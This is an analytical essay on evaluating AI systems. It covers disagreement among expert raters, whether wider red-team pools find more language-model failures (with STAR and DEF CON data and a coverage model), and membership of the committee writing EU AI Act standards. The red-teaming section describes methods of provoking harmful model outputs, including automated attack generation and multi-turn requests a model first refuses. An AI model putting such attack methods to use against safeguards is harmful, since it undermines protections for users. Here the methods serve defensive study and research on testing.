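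If the split had been published, the developers of these four models would have learned that, judged by one approach to psychiatry, nearly all of their replies failed on boundaries. They could respond by adding a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Rater B might then object that the reminder sounds cold, and Jafari and colleagues accept that strict boundaries can drive away people who have no other support. Patients have a good claim to be consulted on how strict the boundaries should be, because the psychiatrists have already applied their training and still disagree.

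### Agreement on gross errors

Defenders of expert panels can reply that disagreement over degrees matters little if experts agree about the worst cases. The bottom of the psychiatrists' severity scale covers replies that encourage self-harm or give lethal doses, and a psychiatrist seems very unlikely to pass one. If a developer blocks anything that scores 1 or 2 for harm, scores of 3, 4 and 5 for the same reply count as strong disagreement in the statistics but lead to the same decision. The psychiatrists' high average scores on harm suggest that their disagreements were often of this kind.

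The reply works less well for boundaries, where Rater C's usual score of 2 and Rater A's 4 fall on opposite sides of such a cut-off. It is weaker still in the medical study, where eight of the ten experts let through the plainly false skin-thickness myth. Experts probably agree about errors that would shock any of them, and agree less about errors that sound like ordinary medical advice.

Before relying on a panel, a developer can test whether its experts catch the same serious faults. It can add replies with known faults, such as a dangerous drug combination or advice to stop a medication abruptly, to the ones being rated and record which faults each expert catches. If nearly all the experts catch nearly all the faults, a small panel is enough to screen for them, and disagreements about tone and disclaimers can go to a separate, more varied group. If different experts miss different faults,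 a flag from one expert should be enough to send a reply for review. If they all miss the same faults, the panel needs someone with different knowledge.

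## Does a wider red-team pool find more failures?

A red-team pool can miss a failure because nobody thinks of an input that triggers it, or because somebody triggers it and sees nothing wrong with the output. Supporters of wider pools expect similar testers to neglect the same parts of a system.

There seems to be no conclusive controlled comparison of wider and narrower pools. Such an experiment would give a specialist pool and a mixed pool of equal size the same model, hours and instructions, and the same judges would count the distinct failures each pool found. The existing evidence comes from what particular pools have found, an experiment on part of the question, and practitioners' accounts.

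### Early pools

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports on a large exercise in which crowd workers tried to make Anthropic's models behave badly. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. They thought that a pool with more domain experts might have tried. Staff who tested the models informally also found kinds of failure that were missing from the crowd workers' data. Some workers raised subjects that took expertise to assess, and the researchers were unsure whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

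OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counts lived experience as well as domain knowledge as expertise. It acknowledges that the selection of testers "introduces some biases", which probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. A company can know that its pool was skewed but not which failures it missed as a result, because it has no record of failures that nobody looked for.

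Few developers publish the make-up of their pools. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) report that most testers in earlier exercises by Anthropic and Google identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. They suspect that pools were even less varied when organisers did not try to recruit widely.

Since then, developers have mostly looked for variety among experts. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, announced in 2023, consists of outside AI specialists and domain experts from many fields, and its embedded assessors are all research organisations.

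### Public events

Members of the public have taken part in red-teaming mainly at organised events. The largest early one took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe it in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Over three days, participants tested models from eight developers and competed for points by finding failures of 21 kinds, including factual errors and bias. The organisers later published a set of the conversations.

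What participants found at red-teaming events depended partly on who they were. A community college student at DEF CON asked about her small home town in India and got only a generic answer. At an event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, a model couldn't answer a question about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge for image generators, testers found that an innocent-looking request about people eating certain foods produced racist stereotypes. A virologist or a security engineer would probably not have looked for any of these failures, but the examples don't show how many similar ones there are or how much harm they do.

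Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics that different pools explored. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from Anthropic's exercise, DEF CON and their own study, and a similar sample of conversations in which ordinary users had complained about a Google model's behaviour. Software grouped the conversations by similarity into twenty topics. The table combines some of these topics.

| Topics | Anthropic's crowd workers | DEF CON | STAR | Users' complaints |
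|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Racism and bias over race or gender | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Advice, recommendations, software and images | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1% | 44% |

The last row may matter most for a developer. Complaints about advice, recommendations, software and images made up almost half of what users objected to, but the three red-team exercises rarely covered these subjects. Part of the gap has explanations other than neglect by the testers. Users may complain about an answer that is merely useless, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files. The conversations also came from different models, and the models' styles may have affected the sorting. Even so, all three pools neglected mostly the same subjects, though they differed greatly from one another.

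The table also shows how far instructions can steer a pool. Weidinger and colleagues told many of their testers to target racial and gender bias, and 42 per cent of the conversations were about it. They describe the instructions at DEF CON as more open, but Singh and colleagues report that the contest had 21 set categories, so its design may explain some of the interest in passwords. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people given a list of known problems tend to fall back on it even when the organisers encourage them to look further. A developer can therefore direct almost any pool to a known risk, but finding an unknown one depends more on the testers' own ideas.

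### Testers and annotators from the targeted group

STAR comes closest to an experiment on who should do the testing. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, trying in each to make it break one rule of a safety policy. Computer-generated instructions named the rule, how hard to push and the kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. Weidinger and colleagues arranged for about half of the attacks on each group to come from its members and the rest from other people. The researchers expected members to know the usual insults and stereotypes better, and so to attack more as a real abuser would.

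Members didn't do significantly better than outsiders. They got the model to break their assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for outsiders. When any broken rule counted, members succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts and outsiders in 35 per cent, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Background mattered more among the people who judged the conversations. Two annotators rated each conversation, and if their ratings were far apart, a third rated it too and explained their rating. For attacks on a particular group, Weidinger and colleagues normally used annotators from that group, but they also collected some ratings from outsiders. Group members thought the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. For outsiders, the study's text gives 30 per cent and its tables give 38 or 39. None of these outsider figures can be quite right, because the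 tables also give 40 or 41 per cent for hate speech and 41 per cent for stereotypes, and a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts. The real gap is probably closer to 5 points than to 15. It was statistically significant for hate speech alone, at about 10 points, but not for stereotypes, at 3.

Annotators who belonged to a group more often flagged indirect references to it and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer.

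These results suggest that a developer gains more by having members of the targeted group judge the outputs than by having them carry out the attacks. But STAR tested only part of the case for a wide pool. The instructions told all testers which group and which rule to attack, so their backgrounds couldn't affect where they looked, which is where supporters of wide pools expect background to matter most. The study also compared how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failures each set of testers found. Two pools can have the same success rate even if one keeps finding the same failure and the other finds a new one each time.

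Weidinger and colleagues struggled to recruit a pool spread evenly across ethnic and gender groups, and fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Of all the study's participants, 55 per cent were white, 7 per cent were Asian and about 4 per cent were over 54. All of them lived in the United States.

### How many failures a mixed pool might find

A hypothetical example shows when a mixed pool should find more failures. Suppose an AI system has 100 failures. Sixty take specialist knowledge to find, such as a mistake in its advice on drug interactions. The other forty arise in everyday use, such as an insult in local slang or bad advice to a tenant. A specialist tester has a 30 per cent chance of finding each specialist failure and a 2 per cent chance of finding each everyday one. For a lay tester, the chances are 10 per cent for specialist failures and 20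 per cent for everyday ones.

If the testers work independently, the chance that a whole pool misses a failure is the product of each member's chance of missing it. The chance that ten specialists all miss a given specialist failure is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so they find about 58 of the sixty. Their chance of all missing a given everyday failure is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so they find about 7 of the forty.

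| Pool of ten | Specialist failures found | Everyday failures found | Total | Score if a specialist failure counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 58.3 | 7.3 | 66 | 299 |
| 8 specialists, 2 lay | 57.2 | 18.2 | 75 | 304 |
| 5 specialists, 5 lay | 54.0 | 28.2 | 82 | 298 |
| 10 lay | 39.1 | 35.7 | 75 | 231 |

A specialist working alone finds about 19 failures and a lay tester about 14, so a developer that hired by individual results would hire only specialists. Two specialists also find slightly more than one specialist and one lay tester. With three or more testers, a mixed pool finds more than specialists alone, because each additional specialist mostly finds failures the others have already found. The best pool of ten has four specialists and six lay testers, who together find nearly 83 failures.

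A simple count of failures gives a leaked toxin recipe the same weight as a clumsy remark about somebody's home town. If a specialist failure counts about five times as much as an everyday one, a pool of ten specialists scores the same as a pool of five specialists and five lay testers, and above that weight it scores higher. At five times, though, a pool of eight specialists and two lay testers still does better than ten specialists. Swapping one of the ten specialists for a lay tester loses about half a specialist failure and gains six everyday ones, so the all-specialist pool is best only if a specialist failure counts more than about 12 times as much as an everyday one.

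The result depends heavily on how often specialists miss everyday failures. If their chance of finding one were 15 per cent instead of 2 per cent, ten specialists would find 90 failures and the mixed pool 88. The mixed pool would also find slightly fewer than the specialists if 90 of the 100 failures were specialist ones. Nobody knows these proportions for a real system, although users' complaints suggest that everyday failures are common.

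The model also makes the strong assumption that testers find failures independently of one another. If the five lay testers were so alike that together they found no more than one of them would alone, the mixed pool would find just 62 failures. This could happen if they were all students at the same college, or if a contest led them to chase the same easy points. The model also gives every failure of one kind the same chance of being found. In practice, some failures are much harder to find than others, and any pool will miss more of those.

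Finally, the model doesn't separate provoking a failure from noticing it. A lay tester may get a dangerous answer out of a system without realising it is dangerous, as in Anthropic's exercise. A developer can reduce this problem by having specialists read the lay testers' conversations. If that raised a lay tester's effective chance of finding a specialist failure from 10 to 20 per cent, the mixed pool would find about 85.

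### What practitioners say is missing

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people who organise, study or take part in red-teaming, most of them in 2023, and found them divided over untrained testers. An AI governance expert they call Zhì complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing". Zhì said companies increasingly rely on people off the street, or on people whose expertise has nothing to do with AI, and nobody asks why their findings should count. An algorithm auditor they call Grace took nearly the opposite view. She argued that a security team needs people who think like the skilled hackers it defends against, but anyone can use a chatbot, so computer scientists are poor stand-ins for its users.

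Zhì and Grace are partly talking about different failures. Zhì's objection is strong for the sixty specialist failures in the model, and Grace's is strong for the forty everyday ones. Zhì also has a point about everyday failures, since untrained testers may report harmless oddities and waste reviewers' time. Singh and colleagues cite Anthropic, which found that public red-teaming tends to produce general types of harm rather than clear accounts of high-risk threats.

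The interviewees wanted technical expertise, domain expertise and lived experience in the pool. A physician who also works on machine learning said that models do well on medical examination questions, but that these don't reflect medical practice, and that a practising doctor knows where a model is likely to fail. Singh and colleagues warn that testers who know a system thoroughly tend to look for the faults they already expect, while those who know little about it have trouble working out where to begin.

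For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test questions for red-teaming language models. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Some thought outside expertise would help, but none had worked with anyone outside computer science specifically on red-teaming.

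Several of their stories show the problems this causes. One had trouble deciding whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another found that when a model was asked whether long phone use harms eyesight, it gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English but dismissed the worry in Chinese and told the user to carry on. Someone testing in only one language would have seen only one of these answers. Nineteen of the 22 concentrated on single questions, although a model may refuse a request at first and comply later in the conversation.

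A narrow choice can also affect later work by other people. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, usually along with their definitions of harm. One person, choosing what to sample, left out most false stories about celebrities because they seemed less serious than illegal advice. Another built a new collection about stigmatised groups and kept only the groups that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Other researchers who later test their models with such collections will overlook the same harms without deciding to.

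The 22 don't represent red-teamers in general. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had published work on text, and they left out projects on security exploits and code. They invited 16 people in industry, but only three accepted. The teams inside large companies may well be more mixed.

### Confidentiality, pay and distress

A wide pool helps only if the testers report what they find. Companies usually require contracted testers to sign confidentiality agreements, and most practitioners consider these necessary because developers would otherwise hesitate to show outsiders unfinished systems. But Singh and colleagues found that some contracted testers with a public role decided not to tell the company about a safety problem, because the agreement might then have stopped them from speaking or writing about it. People who campaign on a harm are the most likely to face this choice,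 and they are among the people developers recruit to widen a pool. Developers could reduce the problem by letting testers publish after a fixed period for repairs. One interviewee proposed that governments and foundations pay testers, so that testers don't depend on the companies they test.

Public events avoid the confidentiality problem, but they come late. Organising the public is easier once a system is on the market, and Singh and colleagues object that the public can then test only what companies have already built. Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer can't take them back if testers then find a dangerous ability. To find such abilities in time, a wide pool would have to start work before release, under the same restrictions as the specialists.

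Pay affects what testers look for. Anthropic's researchers noticed that some crowd workers took shortcuts to earn more by finishing more tasks, such as reusing one request many times with a word or two changed. In a coverage model, this amounts to one tester finding the same failure repeatedly. Companies have also paid workers in different countries very different rates for similar tasks, which one practitioner called a human rights issue. An academic who tests for several companies said the work deepened her expertise, but she had a salary to live on and recognised that temporary contracts without benefits suit other people less well. STAR paid people for their time, at or above the local living wage, to remove the incentive to rush. Its testers spent 1,614 hours on the conversations, about 12 minutes on each.

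Testers also seldom learn what came of their work. A contracted tester told Singh and colleagues that the company said it might use the testers' questions to update its safety filters, but he never found out whether it had. This affects recruitment, because people who joined to protect their community have little reason to come back if they can't see any effect.

Red-teaming can be upsetting, and matching testers to targets may make it more so, since testers then spend hours prompting a model to insult them. Weidinger and colleagues built rest breaks and ways of opting out into the task. Their results give developers a fairly good reason to leave the attacks to volunteers of any background and save members of the targeted group for the judging, where their knowledge made a difference. Annotators would still have to read the insults, but fewer people would be exposed to them.

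### Automated testing

A developer might argue that it no longer needs people for breadth, because software can try far more test questions than any pool could. DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early example, in which one language model wrote half a million test questions for a chatbot and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies. Automated testing can also trace a failure to its source. The researchers found an offensive joke that occurred hundreds of times in the chatbot's training data, and recommended removing it.

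Large numbers of questions don't guarantee variety, however. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke more offensive replies, one version succeeded over 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word. Like the crowd workers with their shortcuts, it kept repeating what worked. Of the questions that people had written for an earlier collection, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the model's, and the researchers concluded that the two methods find different failures.

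That evidence is old, and today's models are far better at writing varied and inventive questions. But a person or a model still has to recognise the failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who helped to run a competition that produced over two million conversations, too many for people to read. Organisers of large exercises therefore leave much of the judging to other models. Those models apply their makers' definition of harm, and Singh and colleagues point out that language models can associate the names of some groups with negative words, which leads to false alarms and missed failures.

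The invented system with 100 failures shows how much the judge matters. Suppose automated testing provokes 90 per cent of all the failures, and its judge recognises 80 per cent of the specialist ones but only 20 per cent of the everyday ones. Automated testing and ten human specialists together find about 73 failures. With five specialists and five lay testers instead, the total is about 89. The wider pool therefore adds 16 failures, almost as many as it did without automation. If the judge recognised 80 per cent of both kinds, the totals would be about 90 and 95, and the wider pool would add only 5.

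So the reply succeeds only if the automated judge flags what ordinary users would notice. A developer can test this by giving the judge conversations that people from different groups have already flagged, including the indirect insults that STAR's outside annotators tended not to flag, and counting how many it flags.

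## Who writes the European AI standards, and does wider membership matter?

Developers can ignore what their red-teamers find, but companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe will find it much harder to ignore the standards written by JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Campaigners say big technology companies dominate the committee, but the European Commission says most of its members come from outside industry.

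### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The Commission asks a standards organisation to write the standard, checks the result and cites it in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. Because of this legal effect, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

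The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and issued a revised request in 2025. The subjects include risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with such matters as the flammability of toys. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights, and asked how anyone could translate human rights into standards. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so in many cases no outside inspector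 will correct a poor choice in the standards.

### National bodies as the way in

Most experts reach JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. An expert joins the national body, usually for a fee, and asks for a place on its "mirror committee" for AI, which agrees on the country's position. Experts nominated by the national body then join JTC 21's working groups, where they draft text and speak for themselves or their employers. The national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts.

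Companies with offices in several countries gain from this arrangement, because they can join the national body in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous member described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then later learning that they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected these accounts in interviews with more than ten people. The accounts show that companies do this, but not how often.

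The same investigation found that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders are not allowed to depart from the position agreed in their own country. But one JTC 21 expert said a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a text without conviction.

France, Britain and the Netherlands are among the few countries whose national bodies publish who sits on their AI committees. Industry holds more than half the seats on each. Civil society holds 4 per cent of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. These committees decide how their countries vote, so adding civil society members only to JTC 21's working groups would leave the votes largely unchanged.

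### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members. Two months later the committee's own Task Group on Inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. The results of the count and the questionnaire seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143 whom it found online | 146 who answered, of 195 eligible |
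| Method | LinkedIn searches and other public profiles | Members' own answers |
| Finding | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |

Much of the gap may come from how consultants are counted. The 55 per cent consists of 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped together because consultants work for clients, often large companies. A self-employed consultant answering a questionnaire could reasonably call herself independent. If all 24 consultants were counted outside industry, industry's share of the same 143 people would fall to 38 per cent and everyone else's would rise to 62, and both organisations could be describing the same committee accurately.

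Each method also missed people. The Commission had more than 200 registered experts on its list at the time, so the LinkedIn searches missed at least 58. The searches may also have over-represented consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their place on the committee, while civil servants gain little from doing so, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect such a bias. The questionnaire missed 49 people, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that nobody can guarantee the respondents are representative. If the non-industry majority among respondents was as narrow as possible, 74 to 72, at least 26 of the 49 who didn't answer would have to come from companies for industry to hold a majority of all 195. If 60 per cent of respondents came from outside industry, at least 40 would have to.

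The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though the Commission had no official figures. Its later reply to the Ombudsman cited the questionnaire, which found the opposite. The committee probably didn't change that much in a few months, so it is more likely that people were counted differently or that the Commission's earlier impression was wrong.

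Outsiders can't settle the matter, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members. Their online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission can see that list but says it holds no record of the experts' employers. A code of conduct also bars members from revealing, without consent, who said what outside the official minutes or whom the speaker works for. Consultants don't have to declare their clients.

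Even a reliable headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then works from their text. A committee in which most members come from universities and public bodies could still spend its meetings amending text that companies wrote.

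### Stakeholder organisations and their money

EU law guarantees four organisations a non-voting place in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. The EU funds their work on standards in all fields, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
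| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work with little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

The organisation that leads the work on inclusiveness gets the smallest grant, less than half as much as the environmental coalition, which has little to do with AI standards. Groups that know more about the rights at stake, such as 5Rights, a children's rights organisation, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, have no guaranteed place but still take part. The EU offers some money for outside experts through separate grants and a scheme called StandICT.eu.

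A Commission evaluation from June 2025 concluded that EU funding mostly offsets what the four organisations spend. But the evaluation compared the grants with the cost of the work the organisations manage to do, not the cost of matching a large company. Giorgi said that gathering trade unions' views while also attending meetings is a full-time job. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A member from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents, and found that some of the other members had been writing standards for twenty years and knew the rules by heart.

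Small organisations also have to follow SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but may not be able to join it. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled SC 42's. The four stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and Dornier said that attending would require them to double their resources.

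Small Business Standards and ETUC started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. It meets monthly, with a few industry representatives and Commission officials taking part. Its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. Because the drafts are confidential, the newsletter describes each one in a paragraph and refers readers to their national body for more. The task group has made the committee easier to follow, but outsiders who want to change a draft still have to join the committee or wait for the public enquiry, when anyone can comment on the finished draft.

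### Has wider membership changed a text?

The best-documented dispute over wording concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Others objected because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, the expert said, a firm could have balanced harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit".

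The committee eventually agreed to start its own standard and go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act. The expert added that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it in a regulatory setting. Several of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described SC 42 as much less diverse than JTC 21, so this looks like a broader group catching a problem that a narrower one had missed.

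But the two committees differed in more than their membership. JTC 21 was writing for a particular law, and Commission officials attended its meetings to explain that law. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected on engineering grounds that the international standard concerns organisations while the Act concerns products. A committee of only company engineers might have rejected the standard for the same reasons, if only because the Commission would not have cited it.

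Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, though Dornier thought their impact would be clear only once the national bodies had voted. The later draft on risk management covers fundamental rights and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people. Civil society members would have asked for this, but the Act already requires companies to consider vulnerable groups, so the draft would probably include the passage without them.

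CEN and CENELEC hold better evidence of whether wider membership matters than either headcount provides. When a draft goes to public enquiry, its editor collects the comments and proposes a response to each. With that record and the commenters' affiliations, a researcher could count how many proposals from companies, unions and consumer groups the editor accepted. She would have to separate spelling corrections from changes of substance and allow for members who ask only for what they expect to get, and she would miss changes that members agreed on in conversation. No outsider can do this at present, because CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part.

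### The six late drafts

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were happy for the European work to stall. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to hand six delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, and project leaders there protested.

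CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the plan as an "exceptional and temporary measure". The working groups would receive each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote, publish the standard and deal with any comments in the next version.

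There is a reasonable case for this, because the active experts know the drafts and nobody would have to spend months teaching newcomers the procedure. Without standards, companies have to work out for themselves what the Act requires, which is hardest for small ones. The small group could also include public-interest members, since the few civil society experts on the committee are very active in its debates.

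The change to the enquiry may matter more than the size of the drafting group. For organisations that can't afford to attend regular meetings, the enquiry is the main chance to influence a text. Under the October plan, a consumer group could persuade the committee that a clause was dangerous, and the clause could still be published and left for a later edition to correct. By then, companies would have built their procedures around the first edition and would have a reason to resist the change.

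The delay also affected the law. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules. JTC 21 was meeting in Copenhagen at the time, and Commission officials were pressing it to deliver what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue" standards. The package would have tied the start of the Act's high-risk obligations to the availability of standards, so anyone able to slow the committee could have postponed those obligations. The version that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

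The quality management standard was the first to complete the process. The public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, closed in late January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed because too few national members voted for it and those who did represented too small a share of the population under CEN and CENELEC's weighting, so the formal vote could not be skipped. ETUC reported that the experts would spend five days in London in March going through contested comments. Later in the year the Commission cited the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

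So the wider group of national members and commenters did stop a draft that the committee had thought ready. It is unclear from the vote whether the national bodies wanted stronger protection for the public or lighter duties for companies. Revising the text did not cause a severe delay. The Commission cited the standard within about ten months of the failed vote, which is less time than the committee lost arguing over ISO/IEC 42001.

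Members' values probably matter more in some of the other drafts than in a quality management standard, which mostly describes procedures. The risk management draft sets out methods for deciding whether a company has reduced risk to an acceptable level, and another draft covers how to measure and treat bias. By February 2026 the risk management draft had gone to the Commission for review before its public enquiry, and the committee hoped to submit the bias draft by mid-June.

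### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for more balanced membership, under rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

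The European Commission refused, saying that the minutes and lists belong to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that earn money from standards, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. It argued that the 2024 judgment on public access covers only standards the Commission has already cited, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argued that applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, because members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and would deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

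That last argument is a good reason not to ban members with a stake in the standards, but it doesn't count against naming them. JTC 21 could keep every Microsoft and IBM expert and publish who employs them. The French, British and Dutch bodies already publish the members of their AI committees and still operate, which also weakens the commercial argument against publishing names. The commercial argument is stronger for draft texts, since a free draft might compete with the standard that national bodies sell.

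The Commission's point about drafts follows from the case law, but it has the awkward result that the public gains the right to read a standard only once the text is settled. Before that, people can join a national body or comment during the enquiry, though under the October 2025 plan the committee could leave those comments for the next edition.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had explained its monitoring and its efforts to make the process inclusive, but she still saw important issues with transparency. She noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public might also have an overriding interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal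 means the Commission has to demand more openness.

The Commission already has one such means, the standardisation request. Its request for the AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included smaller firms and societal groups. The Commission could ask for these reports to include a public table of members by employer and, for consultants, by client. CEN and CENELEC could decline a request on those terms, but they would give up their role in a major EU law.

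On 27 November 2026 European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel an EU institution to act, so the effect depends on how the Commission responds.

### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the AI Act calls for a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply until standards exist. The Commission appointed chairs to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and 430 sent written submissions.

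The chairs produced a first draft in November 2024 and the Commission published the final code in July 2025, about eight months later. JTC 21 took about three and a half years to go from the Commission's request to its first cited standard. The comparison is uneven, because the code consists of voluntary commitments for a small number of large developers. The standards have to cover high-risk systems from exam marking to medical devices, and the Commission's checklist requires their tests to be reproducible.

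The decision rule also explains some of the difference. A thousand people could comment on drafts of the code without slowing it much, largely because the chairs decided which comments to accept. In JTC 21, members seek consensus and the national bodies then vote, so each additional member can delay a text. A seat in JTC 21 therefore gives affected groups more influence than commenting on the code, unless the chairs are sympathetic.

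Corporate Europe Observatory thought the code was even friendlier to industry than the standards. Model developers met the chairs in dedicated workshops that other stakeholders could not attend, and the group expected the developers to do most of the work. The outcome doesn't entirely fit that prediction, since Meta refused to sign the final code and complained that it went beyond the Act. But developers may have weakened the text in the workshops and still disliked what remained. Again, outsiders can't tell, because there is no record of who asked for which change.

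The code was able to address contested questions more directly, such as what counts as a systemic risk, because a few appointed people were responsible for the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews showed that members of JTC 21 have mostly avoided such questions.

### Who should settle the contested rules

Some critics of JTC 21 want more civil society members, with funding and votes. Others think a better mix of members can't solve the problem, because a private committee shouldn't decide how far companies may limit people's rights. They want the Commission or the legislature to decide, since both answer to voters, at least indirectly, and must follow rules on access to documents. BEUC takes this view in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) and asks for requirements clear enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and for an internal Commission board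 to check that new product laws don't delegate lawmaking to those bodies.

The AI Act lets the Commission do part of this by writing its own "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, but that it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

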